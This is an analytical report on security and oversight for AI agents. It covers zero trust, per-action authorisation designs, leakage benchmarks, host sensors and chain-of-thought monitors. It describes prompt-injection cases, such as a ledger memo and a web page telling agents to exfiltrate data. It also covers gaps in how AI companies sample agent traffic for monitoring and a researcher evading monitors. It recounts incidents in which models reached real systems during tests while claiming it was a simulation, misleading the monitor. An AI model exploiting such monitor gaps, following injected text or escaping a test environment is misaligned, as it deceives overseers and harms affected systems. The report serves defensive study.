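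In 2014, Ward and Beyer expected that a long tail of programs, such as desktop software with its own private protocols, would be hard to move. By 2016, Google had moved the vast majority of its web applications, but Cittadini and colleagues describe several exceptions. Remote desktop software was too sensitive to delay for all its traffic to go through the proxy, so the proxy authorised each session at the start and the two computers then communicated without it. Google built encrypted tunnels for some third-party software that could not present a certificate or assumed a direct connection. In these cases, the proxy could record that a session had begun but not what the user did in it.

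### The federal standard and the evidence on adoption

The term "zero trust" comes from John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester. It means deciding each request on identity, device and context, without trusting it because of its network location. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the standards agency NIST as SP 800-207, is the US government's reference account. It gives two reasons for no longer relying on perimeters. An organisation with several networks, remote staff and cloud services has no single boundary to guard, and an intruder who gets past a boundary can move freely between internal systems. Rose, Borchert and colleagues advise designers to assume that an attacker is already inside.

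In NIST's model, as the software company Tetrate summarises it, a policy decision point decides each access request, and policy enforcement points apply the decision where the traffic flows. In BeyondCorp, the access control engine made the decisions and the proxy enforced them. InfoQ's infrastructure gateway for agents has a similar design, with a separate policy engine.

Zero trust added more checkpoints, moved them closer to the resources they protect, and made each one responsible for less. These new parts can also fail. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the access decision process, denial of service, stolen credentials and insiders among the threats to a zero trust design.

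Organisations also kept their firewalls. Rose and colleagues expected most of them to run both zero trust and perimeter security while modernising their systems. They describe zero trust as a set of principles and note that many organisations already had some elements of it in 2020. An organisation can therefore truthfully report that it has adopted zero trust while much of its network still depends on the perimeter.

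The US government made the move to zero trust official policy on 26 January 2022, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-09 to federal agencies. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) set a goal of "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity", which agencies had to reach by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. OMB expected the full move to take many years. According to GovWin's *OMB Puts Federal Agencies on the Path to Zero Trust Cybersecurity* (2022), until the 2024 budget cycle agencies had to find the money internally or apply to a modernisation fund, so regular funding could arrive only in the year of the deadline.

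Targets and guidance are much easier to find than measurements of what organisations have achieved. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* presents example systems, built with 24 collaborators, which show that the designs can work with real products. However, the guidance is voluntary and gives little information about how many organisations follow it. Accounts of Google's migration are far more detailed, but Google employees wrote them, and few organisations have comparable engineering resources. Even an agency that met the federal deadline would have reached only an early stage of zero trust. The evidence supports a wide change in what security engineers recommend and a slower, less certain change in what organisations run.

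### How far the comparison with agents holds

Google's access proxy was a single inspection point and worked well for web applications, so the history does not show that such a point cannot work. The practice that failed was treating a position inside the network as permission. A tool gateway that checks every call avoids this mistake, but the systems around it may not. For example, an internal database may accept a connection partly because it comes from the company's own network.

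The comparison holds well where activity stops crossing the boundary. Firewalls became less useful even while working correctly, because people moved their work to laptops and encrypted web connections for ordinary business reasons. Agents' work can shift in the same way, from remote tools to a local shell. An allowed destination is also much like the web traffic that every firewall had to let through. The egress proxy that let files leave Claude Cowork had the same problem that Simmonds described in 2004.

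A coding agent on a developer's computer starts inside the network perimeter, with the developer's files and often the developer's credentials. A system that trusts insiders by default will trust the agent too. Zero trust would at least make the customer database check who is making a request, and would keep an agent that needs only the code repository out of the finance system.

The check is less useful when the agent has the developer's identity. Suppose a coding agent uses the developer's laptop and login token to approve a change in the code review tool. BeyondCorp's proxy would forward the request because the developer belongs to the engineering group, the laptop is in good standing, and both have high trust levels. It would also forward the request if the agent were approving a malicious change because of instructions hidden in a file. Zero trust checks whether a requester is entitled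 to access, so it doesn't catch an agent that misuses access it is entitled to.

This weakness is not new, since human insiders can also misuse their access. But an employee usually has to choose to misuse it, while anyone who can put text in front of an agent may be able to redirect it. Limiting each requester's access reduces the damage in both cases, though it does not identify the misuse.

BeyondCorp also assumed that a person was using the device. A password and second factor show that the engineer was present at login, but not that the engineer made each later request. In *Beyond Zero*, a proposed extension of BeyondCorp, Valente and Zalewski (2026) say that this assumption no longer suffices. Zero trust never required it, since Rose and colleagues included applications and other non-human entities among the subjects that request access. An agent with its own identity could have narrower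 rights than the developer, and the database log would show whether the agent or the developer had connected.

Agents can also be easier to confine than company laptops, which had to leave the building when employees travelled. An agent often has no need to leave its container, so an operator can give it an environment with one exit and nothing valuable inside. Braden and colleagues pointed out in 1994 that for an organisation with only one machine, the machine's own boundary and the firewall's are the same. A container that holds one agent and no secrets is close to that case, and an attacker who got inside would find little to steal. The history of perimeters is therefore a fairly weak argument against a gateway for a customer-service agent with three remote tools.

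A coding agent on a developer's laptop is much more like the corporate network of the 1990s, because it is surrounded by valuable files and constantly needs exceptions. The agent's operator also has to control outgoing requests, which early firewalls treated as safer than incoming ones. AT&T's gateway, for example, connected to the internet for insiders and relayed whatever they sent.

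## The case for authorising each action where it takes effect

In the ten-action example, only the resources' own logs recorded all three consequential actions, because a request must reach the database or repository it affects, whatever route it takes. Supporters of a second view of oversight therefore want each action authorised separately at the resource.

BeyondCorp moved partway towards authorising each action, but its proxy mostly decided who could open an application. An agent using an employee's account could then read every document in that application that the employee could. This is often far more than the agent's task needs, and the agent could read the documents much faster than the employee.

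In 2026, two companies published designs that authorise each action instead of each application. Google published Beyond Zero in May. Cloudflare, which carries and filters internet traffic for its customers, published the Agent Access Model in August.

### How Beyond Zero decides

Beyond Zero puts a reasoning engine on top of a layer of fixed rules, which Valente and Zalewski call the floor. The same rules apply to a document whether the request comes from a web page, a program or an MCP tool. The design keeps fixed rules alongside the reasoning engine because administrators can verify the rules in advance, which is hard to do with an AI system's judgements.

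The reasoning engine checks whether an action is safe, given what the company knows about the requester and the data, and returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny or challenge. It has very little time, so AI models prepare most of the background beforehand. They use staff and project records to work out who is assigned to what, and label documents by sensitivity. The results are simple attributes, such as the list of customers an employee currently works for, which a fast rule can look up.

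The engine also takes in access logs from servers, reports of local file access and running processes from employees' devices, and prompts, plans and tool calls from agents. Valente and Zalewski write that device signals need processing first and typically help only in limited cases, such as analysis after an access. Beyond Zero would therefore collect some evidence of local execution but seldom stop it.

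A slower part of the engine analyses series of actions, such as an employee opening 500% more files than their colleagues. Its findings become attributes that affect later requests, including those to other applications. This partly addresses harm that builds up over several permitted calls, which a gateway misses if it checks each call separately.

A challenge requires more information before the action goes ahead. The user may have to explain the request, touch a physical security key, get a manager's approval or take a selfie. Containment lasts longer and removes some or all of the user's access. In some cases only the security team can lift it, perhaps after interviewing the user and their manager.

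### SalesGenie and the planning document

Valente and Zalewski illustrate the design with SalesGenie, an internal agent that is allowed to read sales reports. A user prompts it, and it tries to query a highly sensitive strategic planning document in Google Drive.

1. BeyondCorp's check passes. The agent and the user both have valid certificates and identities, and both have permission to read sales reports.
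2. Beyond Zero looks up the user, who works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast. The user's risk score is already raised because of other recent requests unrelated to that work.
3. It looks up the document, which has the highest sensitivity label. Normally only the strategy and finance teams use this data, and somebody could trade shares on it illegally.
4. The engine finds a rule that data with this label requires a matching work assignment. The user has none, so the engine issues two challenges.
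5. The user must confirm that they wanted the agent to make this request, and must then get approval from the team that owns the data.
6. The user fails the challenges. Meanwhile, the slower analysis has examined a larger set of the user's actions, and the system contains the user, usually without a person reviewing the decision.

The decisive step here was a fixed rule. AI mainly prepared the labels the rule used, and a wrong label could defeat the rule. If a model had classified the planning document as routine, the rule would not have applied.

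The first challenge also distinguishes cases where the user wanted the document from cases where something in the agent's input led the agent to it, which look identical in a database log.

### How the Agent Access Model limits a task

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* begins with the instruction "Do not trust the run", where a run is one agent's work on one task. Permission for one action does not carry over to the next. Each decision depends on which agent is asking, what task it has, and what protected data the task has already touched.

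An operator writes a template for each kind of task, such as permission to read three named tables for ten minutes. When a task starts, the system calculates a ceiling on its permissions:

ceiling = template ∩ rights of whoever started the task ∩ rights of the agent service ∩ resource owners' rules

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only the permissions that appear in every set. An agent with a narrow template therefore does not get a developer's broad rights. The agent uses a task-scoped credential, which permits only what the task needs and expires when the task ends. The credential works only with a second key, which the harness holds, so a thief who copies the credential alone cannot use it. The tokens follow existing standards for delegation.

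Two mechanisms enforce the ceiling. The harness checks tool calls, and can distinguish a read from an update or limit the arguments. The network layer checks outbound traffic, including connections from other programs that the agent starts. Silverlock calls for the two to fail independently, so that a bug in the harness does not also open the network. However, they share one store of policy and task state, and both must refuse requests if that store fails.

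The harness also finalises the complete request before checking it, then executes exactly that request. InfoQ's infrastructure gateway did not ensure that what ran was what the policy engine had approved.

The most distinctive part is a one-way permission rule, which Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. Policy lists certain events in advance, such as reading protected data, and the permissions that the task loses after each one. If C₀ is the original ceiling and C₁, C₂ and so on are the permissions left after each event, then:

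C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ …

Each set of permissions contains the next, so permissions can stay the same or shrink but never grow. Neither renewing the credential nor getting a person's approval restores a lost permission. Work that needs one has to start as a new task in a fresh environment. Protected data can enter that task only under a label at least as strict as before, unless someone authorised to do so has lowered its classification.

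### The ledger reconciliation

Silverlock's example is a finance agent that runs every night. It fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two of the company's ledgers, and posts a summary to a messaging channel.

The scheduler starts the task at t = 0, and the system sets a ten-minute limit before any of the agent's own logic runs. The agent may fetch the processor's report, read the two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post one kind of summary to the finance channel. It has no general permission to send messages or make web requests.

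At t = 1, the agent fetches the report. Policy classifies the report as protected, so the harness withholds it from the model while the task's permissions are reduced. The task loses access to the processor and its support desk, and keeps only the two ledger reads and the summary. The harness stops any work begun under the old permissions, and the network layer closes the affected connections. The harness releases the report to the model only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. A timeout or missing confirmation blocks the release. The agent then reads the ledgers.

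At t = 2, the agent reads a ledger memo containing an attacker's instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, and it tries to do so. The original ceiling allowed support cases, but the task has since lost that permission, so the harness blocks the attempt. If the agent tries to connect directly, the network layer blocks that too, and the log records both attempts.

The agent can still have its summary posted, but it doesn't write the message. A trusted program checks the result against a fixed format that allows a status and some totals but no free text, then posts it to the finance channel. Otherwise, the agent could leak account details through the one route it still has.

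This design protects the report without needing to detect that the memo is malicious, but it depends on the operator having classified the report correctly and listed the right restrictions. The order of the agent's work also matters. If the ledgers counted as protected too and the agent read them first, it could lose access to the processor before fetching the report.

### Smarter decisions or fewer of them

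Beyond Zero aims to improve each decision, while the Agent Access Model reduces how much there is to decide. Silverlock says the two are compatible because a reasoning engine could judge requests within a ceiling on access. They still work quite differently when each is applied to the other's examples.

Under the Agent Access Model, SalesGenie's template would list sales reports, and SalesGenie could not reach the planning document for any user, so there would be no challenge to answer. But a user with a good reason to see the document would have to start a different task, whereas Beyond Zero would let them ask the document's owner.

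In the ledger example, Beyond Zero would have to detect that attaching an account history to a support case was wrong, even though the agent sometimes opens support cases with this processor. It might well succeed, because the agent's logs would show that nobody had asked for one. The Agent Access Model gets the same result without inferring intent. Silverlock objects to relying on inferred intent because an attacker who can influence the agent's text can also influence the inference.

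Critics have made a related objection to Beyond Zero. In coverage of Valente and Zalewski's paper, a commenter on the forum Hacker News calls "non-deterministic access controls" a terrible idea, and other practitioners say such decisions are harder to test and audit. The objection is fairly weak while the engine only adds restrictions to a fixed minimum, because an error then causes delay or a missed warning. But Valente and Zalewski expect that the engine could later remove some controls, such as security key checks for an employee who behaves as usual, and a wrong judgement could then let an attacker in.

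Challenges also bring back approval fatigue. Valente and Zalewski describe a need to authorise tens of millions of machine-driven actions per second. At 10 million a second, challenging one action in a million would produce 864,000 challenges a day. The Agent Access Model reserves human judgement for changes to templates and for a few high-risk actions already within the ceiling.

The difficulty with this approach is writing the permission templates. A nightly reconciliation does the same thing every time, so an operator can list the permissions it needs. A coding agent looking for the cause of an unfamiliar bug may need almost anything in the repository, and its operator will be tempted to write a template that covers every possibility. Silverlock proposes reviewing the logs and suggesting changes for future tasks, removing unused permissions and adding those whose absence made legitimate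 work fail. A person needs to review these changes, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency.

For predictable tasks, the Agent Access Model seems the better starting point, because an operator can inspect and test its limits before the agent runs. Beyond Zero is more useful where nobody can list the permissions in advance.

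### What the companies have reported and what they sell

Neither design comes with published measurements. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that Google's early prototypes and deployments are "showing improved access abuse detection", but gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or comparison. Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design software company Canva, calls the paper aspirational and points out that Google has not built all the components. Silverlock describes a reference architecture and explains how to build its parts, but reports no test of the whole system.

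Both companies also sell products in this area. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes an agent identity service, a registry of approved tools and a gateway. Silverlock argues that a programmable network and computing platform could hold the credentials, tool checks and egress controls, and Cloudflare sells such a platform. Outside tests would be more useful than further company reports, though the companies' commercial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong.

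One example of a reasoning check is a Google product in preview, which Google Cloud describes as a security layer that evaluates each tool call an agent proposes. A judge model compares the call with the user's request and with company rules written in ordinary language. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) recounts Google's example of a finance agent whose one rule is to keep unreleased results inside the company. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. When hidden text in a document tells the agent to delete drafts, the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

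Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary and recommends trying the policies in a dry run first. The product does not evaluate streamed responses. It checks proposed tool calls at a point such as Google's agent gateway, so it is closer to chokepoint oversight than to a check at the resource.

Cloudflare's products also differ from its model. Cloudflare (2026) announced in October that a client of its MCP server can start with few permissions and request more during a task. The user approves each addition, and the client keeps the permissions it already has. Silverlock would allow such requests only within the task's original ceiling, and never to restore something the task had lost. The announcement doesn't describe a ceiling, so an operator who wanted one would have to add it.

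### Resource owners and unmediated paths

A company can check every action on its own database, but it can do the same for an outside service only if the service offers suitable controls. For example, if an issue tracker lets customers grant access only to all issues or to none, it can't limit an agent to reading just one.

Valente and Zalewski therefore ask software services to accept access decisions from their customers' own policy systems. They also want a standard way to mark each request with the agent, the person responsible and the task. Google has an advantage because it owns Google Drive, the resource in its example, while most companies depend on many suppliers with different permission systems.

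Cloudflare's recent changes show how coarse these permissions can be, even at a company that advocates narrow ones. In September, a month after the company published its model, *Give every teammate and agent the right level of access* (2026) announced that customers could limit access to individual Workers, which are programs that run on Cloudflare's network. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026), agents tend to request every permission they might need. Cloudflare responded by letting developers mark some permissions as optional, so that users can refuse them.

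Some actions have no resource owner to check them. An agent that edits files or runs programs on a developer's laptop uses resources that belong to the account it runs under. The operating system could apply narrower rules, but that requires controls on the machine itself.

The Agent Access Model also depends more on the agent's route than the general view suggests. Its main checks are in the harness and the network. Silverlock says the model's guarantees hold only if programs and traffic cannot bypass these checks, and the model explicitly excludes paths that do. It also cannot prevent a leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, or through an output format that is too broad. A tool gateway needs much the same conditions.

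Suppose a coding agent finds a developer's permanent database password in a file and connects by a route that neither the harness nor the network layer controls. The Agent Access Model would not detect the connection. A check at the database would receive the request, but the request would appear to come from the developer. Beyond Zero might still challenge it if the query did not fit the developer's work. A database that accepted only task-scoped credentials would block it more reliably, which is a good reason to combine the two designs.

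### Harm done with permitted actions

A check on each action determines whether the requester may perform that action on that resource. An agent can pass every check and still cause harm by telling the wrong person something it was allowed to read.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulated office tasks. In each task, an agent gathers information from one user's emails, chats, meetings and other records, then sends something to a manager, a subordinate, a colleague on the same or another team, or someone outside the company. Each of the 125 scenarios has, by default, four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not get. For example, an agent helping with a negotiation might need to send the proposed terms but withhold the lowest price its user would accept.

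Fu and colleagues used three measures:

- Leakage is the share of sensitive items that the agent discloses.
- The violation rate is the share of cases in which it discloses at least one sensitive item.
- Conveyance is the share of necessary items that it passes on.

| Model | Leakage | Violation rate | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 21.3% | 76.9% |
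| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| o3 | 13.4% | 32.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 22.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

Grok-3 disclosed an average of about one of the four sensitive items per case. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate, but it passed on only about half of what the recipient needed, so some of its low rate came from sharing less overall. Across the results, models that conveyed more also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of 0.40.

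Ordinary user behaviour made the problem worse. GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled when users listed relevant sources for it without first removing sensitive ones. Instructions to protect sensitive information helped only somewhat. A general warning cut GPT-5's violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also lowered its conveyance from 93.0% to 81.0%. Asking it to consider whether each item suited the recipient gave a similar violation rate, 22.1%, and lowered conveyance less.

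These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The scenarios and data are synthetic, and another model judged whether the agent had disclosed each item, agreeing with human labels 83% to 91% of the time. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to current products. But the structure of the problem does not depend on the rates, because the user is allowed to read all the records and the message goes to the recipient the user chose.

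Labels on documents would catch some of these leaks, but Fu and colleagues' simulator can put sensitive and harmless material in the same meeting transcript. A rule that blocks the transcript also blocks the information the recipient needs. The one-way permission rule can close other destinations after the agent reads the transcript, but the task requires this one to stay open. A summary of totals alone worked for the ledgers but would be useless for most emails.

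### Agents that serve several people

Both worked examples have one person or system behind the task. Many companies also want agents in shared channels, where people with different permissions ask questions. Silverlock says nobody can yet be confident of building end-to-end access control for this case.

In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to see revenue data and Bob is not. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read. If Bob then asks about it, an answer based on that source would leak the data. The agent could use only what both people are allowed to see, but it would be less useful to Alice. It could work for each person separately, but it would lose the shared context that made it worth having in the channel. Saved answers are another risk, because an answer prepared for Alice may later go to Bob without a new request to the revenue database.

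*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models enforce access permissions themselves. In one test, a model guards a sensitive resource, such as a salary database, while simulated users with and without permission ask about it. Some pretend to have authority or put pressure on the model. The privacy score measures how well the model withholds information from users without permission, and the utility score measures how well it serves users with permission. Both run from 0 to 100.

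Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility, because it often failed to help people who had permission. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for utility, so a model can do well on both. But even a small failure rate is serious for a salary database, and Yang and colleagues recommend authorisation checks outside the model.

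In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) built such checks and tested them on the same benchmark. Their system looks up each person's permissions before the model runs and generates a separate answer for each person. A final program then replaces any answer that contains a secret the person is not allowed to see. All four models got a perfect privacy score. Utility also rose, for example from 0.60 to 0.99 out of 1 for DeepSeek.

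The perfect score largely follows from the method. The final program searches for the text of secrets on a declared list, and the benchmark counts a leak when an answer contains text from that list. An answer that paraphrased a salary figure could pass both checks. The search was still useful, since 6.8% of DeepSeek's test runs leaked a secret before it ran. A company would have to list its secrets in advance, though, which is feasible for salaries and passwords but much harder for the contents of a discussion.

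Silverlock suggests labelling everything the agent retrieves to record whose authority it came under, then comparing the labels with the rights of whoever is asking, once before the data reaches the model and again before an answer leaves. Between those checks, the model may combine several sources into one sentence, and Silverlock warns against relying on the model to preserve the labels. A cautious system could give every answer the strictest label of anything the model had read. In Alice and Bob's channel, one revenue figure would then keep Bob from seeing any later answer that drew on the same context.

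## The case for watching the machine and the agent's reasoning

Checks at the resource seldom cover what an agent does on a developer's laptop, and they reveal little about why it made a request. Supporters of a third view therefore want to monitor the agent itself, whatever route its actions take, by recording what its processes do on the machine and reading what the model writes before it acts.

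In the ten-action example, the host sensor and the model interface had the fullest records. The sensor's record gave little indication of why anything happened, and the model interface's record showed mainly what the agent proposed. Each record is much more useful when someone can match it to the other.

### How AgentSight links a model's text to events on the machine

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a host sensor that does this matching. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside an operating system's kernel. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or make a network connection, so a sensor there can record these events whichever tool or harness caused them.

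AgentSight works as follows:

1. One probe copies the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the software encrypts or decrypts them. This gives AgentSight readable text without a proxy.
2. Another probe records when a process starts a program, opens a file or makes a connection.
3. AgentSight builds a family tree of processes. A filter in the kernel discards events from programs that the agent did not start, directly or indirectly.
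4. It links each model response to later events. It looks at whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether a file name, address or command from the response appears in the event.
5. A second model reads the combined record and writes an assessment with a confidence score.

When the subagent in the ten-action example read the customer database, an ordinary host sensor would have recorded little more than the connection. AgentSight should also be able to identify the subagent as a descendant of the first agent and capture its messages to the model, which would contain the query and probably the rows returned. The records would be much fuller, but coverage would stay at 2/3 because AgentSight would still miss the deployment.

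Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without it. The sensor added 3.4% to the time taken to study a code repository, 4.9% to writing code and 0.4% to compiling a repository, an average of 2.9%. The code-writing task took only about 23 seconds, so the difference was roughly one second, and ordinary variation in the model's response time could account for much of that. The figures also exclude the second model's analysis.

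Only one of the three case studies involved an attack. An agent had to download and build a program, and hidden text on a linked web page instructed it to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task and gave them a high attack score. The record included the file transfer, so the theft had already happened when the model analyzed it.

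The other two cases were about wasted work. A research agent kept repeating a faulty web search and getting the same error. In a team of six coding agents, some repeatedly had to wait for files that others had locked. Zheng and colleagues report no false alarm rate. They also detected only a single attack, which is little evidence of how many attacks the sensor would miss.

The AgentSight paper also describes the boundaries the tool watches as tamper-proof. This holds only if the agent lacks administrator rights, since an administrator can switch off a host sensor. Anderson's 1972 requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof therefore applies to the sensor as much as to a gateway.

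### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. A reasoning monitor is a model that reads this text along with the agent's actions and flags anything suspicious. The argument for using one is that an agent has to plan a hard task somewhere. If it plans in writing, a monitor can read the plan before the agent acts on it, and can tell whether a query serves the task or an attacker, even when the query would be identical in both cases.

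METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has found some support for this argument. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, the most capable models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR concluded that monitoring the reasoning was likely to work.

A METR researcher also spent three weeks playing the part of a model to test Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, and got past the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. If a model has to plan in writing, monitors can read its notes.

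Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives detection rates for a monitor that reads both the model's inputs and its outputs. The monitor flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous or scheming behaviour. In another test, where agents attempted a hidden side task, it flagged 97% of attempts when the agent wrote out its reasoning and 94% when it did not, so written reasoning made little difference there. Against the METR researcher's best strategy, the detection rate was about 0%. Anthropic thinks its current models are unlikely to exploit such weaknesses unless someone describes the weaknesses to them.

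### Why this visibility may not last

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the ability to monitor reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. Their warning carries some weight because the group includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train many of the models in question.

One danger is that models will no longer need to write down their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models can do more without written reasoning, which already casts doubt on the future of this monitoring. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers who want to rely on reasoning monitors must also show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing down its reasoning.

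Another danger is that if a developer scores the reasoning itself during training, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable while it acts as before. Developers try to avoid scoring it, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that the company had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, partly to address this problem. When it later added a live monitor to some training environments, it had to modify the monitor so that models would not learn to evade it.

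When a model's reasoning becomes less informative, developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training method that made models' reasoning more useful to monitors, including in such models. Nobody yet knows how well the improvement survives further training or attempts to evade monitoring.

### How much activity the companies monitor

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the main outside assessment of how AI companies supervise the agents they use internally. It covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

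METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment (a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission) but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but had gaps.

The executive summary gives no coverage figure for any company. METR acknowledges limits on its independence. Until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without any announcement. It could also have details removed. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

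The available coverage figures therefore come from the companies. OpenAI says less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic is outside its monitoring, mostly from bespoke or local setups. METR's summary does not confirm this figure. OpenAI's monitor reads the whole conversation, including the reasoning, and the company says it sends more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. That is fast, but an agent can take many actions in that time.

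The 0.1% is a share of traffic, but coverage here means a share of consequential actions. BeyondCorp's 99.99% figure had the same weakness. The missing traffic also comes from the kind of local setup hardest for anyone else to observe, so it may contain a disproportionate share of consequential actions.

Anthropic's figures are lower but much more detailed. Its April update describes two monitors that cover most of its internal users. Both work offline, reading records after the agent has acted. One reads only the model's output, and the other also reads its input.

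| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common harnesses | Output | 100% |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Tool calls that take actions, from the most common harnesses | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Input and output | A further 0.02% |

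The monitor that reads both also checks anything the output monitor flags. Its 25% sample covers more than it seems to, because the input for a late tool call usually includes much of the earlier session. If sampling is independent, a session with ten such calls has about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of not being sampled at all. At a rate of 0.2%, that chance would be about 98% (0.998¹⁰). An agent in an unusual harness therefore gets far less scrutiny than one in a common harness.

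These rates had changed little by the summer, according to a security blog's account of the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). About half the text from agents in common harnesses reached the monitor that reads both input and output. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its leading models.

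Reading a record also doesn't guarantee that a person will learn of a problem. In April, the monitor that reads both flagged about 1% of the traffic it checked. A second stage discarded 95% of those flags, and researchers reviewed about 50 sessions a week by hand. Anthropic tested the second stage by adding five transcripts of simulated attacks to a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. The monitor flagged two real incidents in which a model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it focuses on more catastrophic risks.

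The offline system left out most evaluations, which test what a model can do. Anthropic logged most of these sessions but generally reviewed only a sample afterwards. This gap mattered in 2026, when Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) doubts for the same reason that the company would notice serious misbehaviour elsewhere.

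### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic later ran several monitors over the transcripts of three of these incidents, including a live classifier it had introduced in August. When this classifier detects that a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In an alignment assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this behaviour. This is encouraging, but Anthropic built the monitors after the first incidents came to light and gives no detection rate, so it is still uncertain how well they would catch an unfamiliar kind of escape.

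Anthropic also tested the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which checks proposed actions before they run, and the offline monitor that reads both input and output:

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor, with the agent's reasoning | Offline monitor, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions |
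| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions | Not reported |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident | Probably would have missed it |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. The offline monitor accepted this account and treated the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

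*Monitorability Is Trainable* lists three ways reasoning monitors can fail: the reasoning omits what the monitor needs, it is too hard to understand, or it is clear but the monitor still reaches the wrong conclusion. The Mythos 5 case doesn't fit neatly into this list. The reasoning was easy to understand, but it described the situation falsely, and Anthropic found weak evidence that the reasoning did not fully match the model's internal state.

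People made a similar mistake. In its first report, on 30 July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model wrote.

Monitors should not ignore the agent's reasoning. In the incident with the internal research model, the offline monitor raised a flag only because the model's reasoning described the harm. Anthropic suggests that the rest of the transcript may not have made it clear that any harm had occurred. An operator could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, then investigate a flag from either. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

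Records from the machine could also help. A log of connections to public internet addresses would have contradicted the claim that everything was simulated, whatever the model wrote. But the monitor has to receive the log as independent evidence. AgentSight's second model reads the agent's messages and the system events together, so a persuasive explanation might mislead it too.

### Cost and privacy

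AgentSight's figures suggest that recording events adds little running time. Analysing them is more expensive, which helps to explain why companies sample their traffic. Weaker monitors would save money, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes experiments in which detection depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. An operator that adopts a stronger agent may therefore also need a stronger monitor.

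A common way to save money is to run a crude filter first. When Anthropic searched for further incidents like those of the summer, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read only the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. Anthropic could run this search because it had kept the transcripts.

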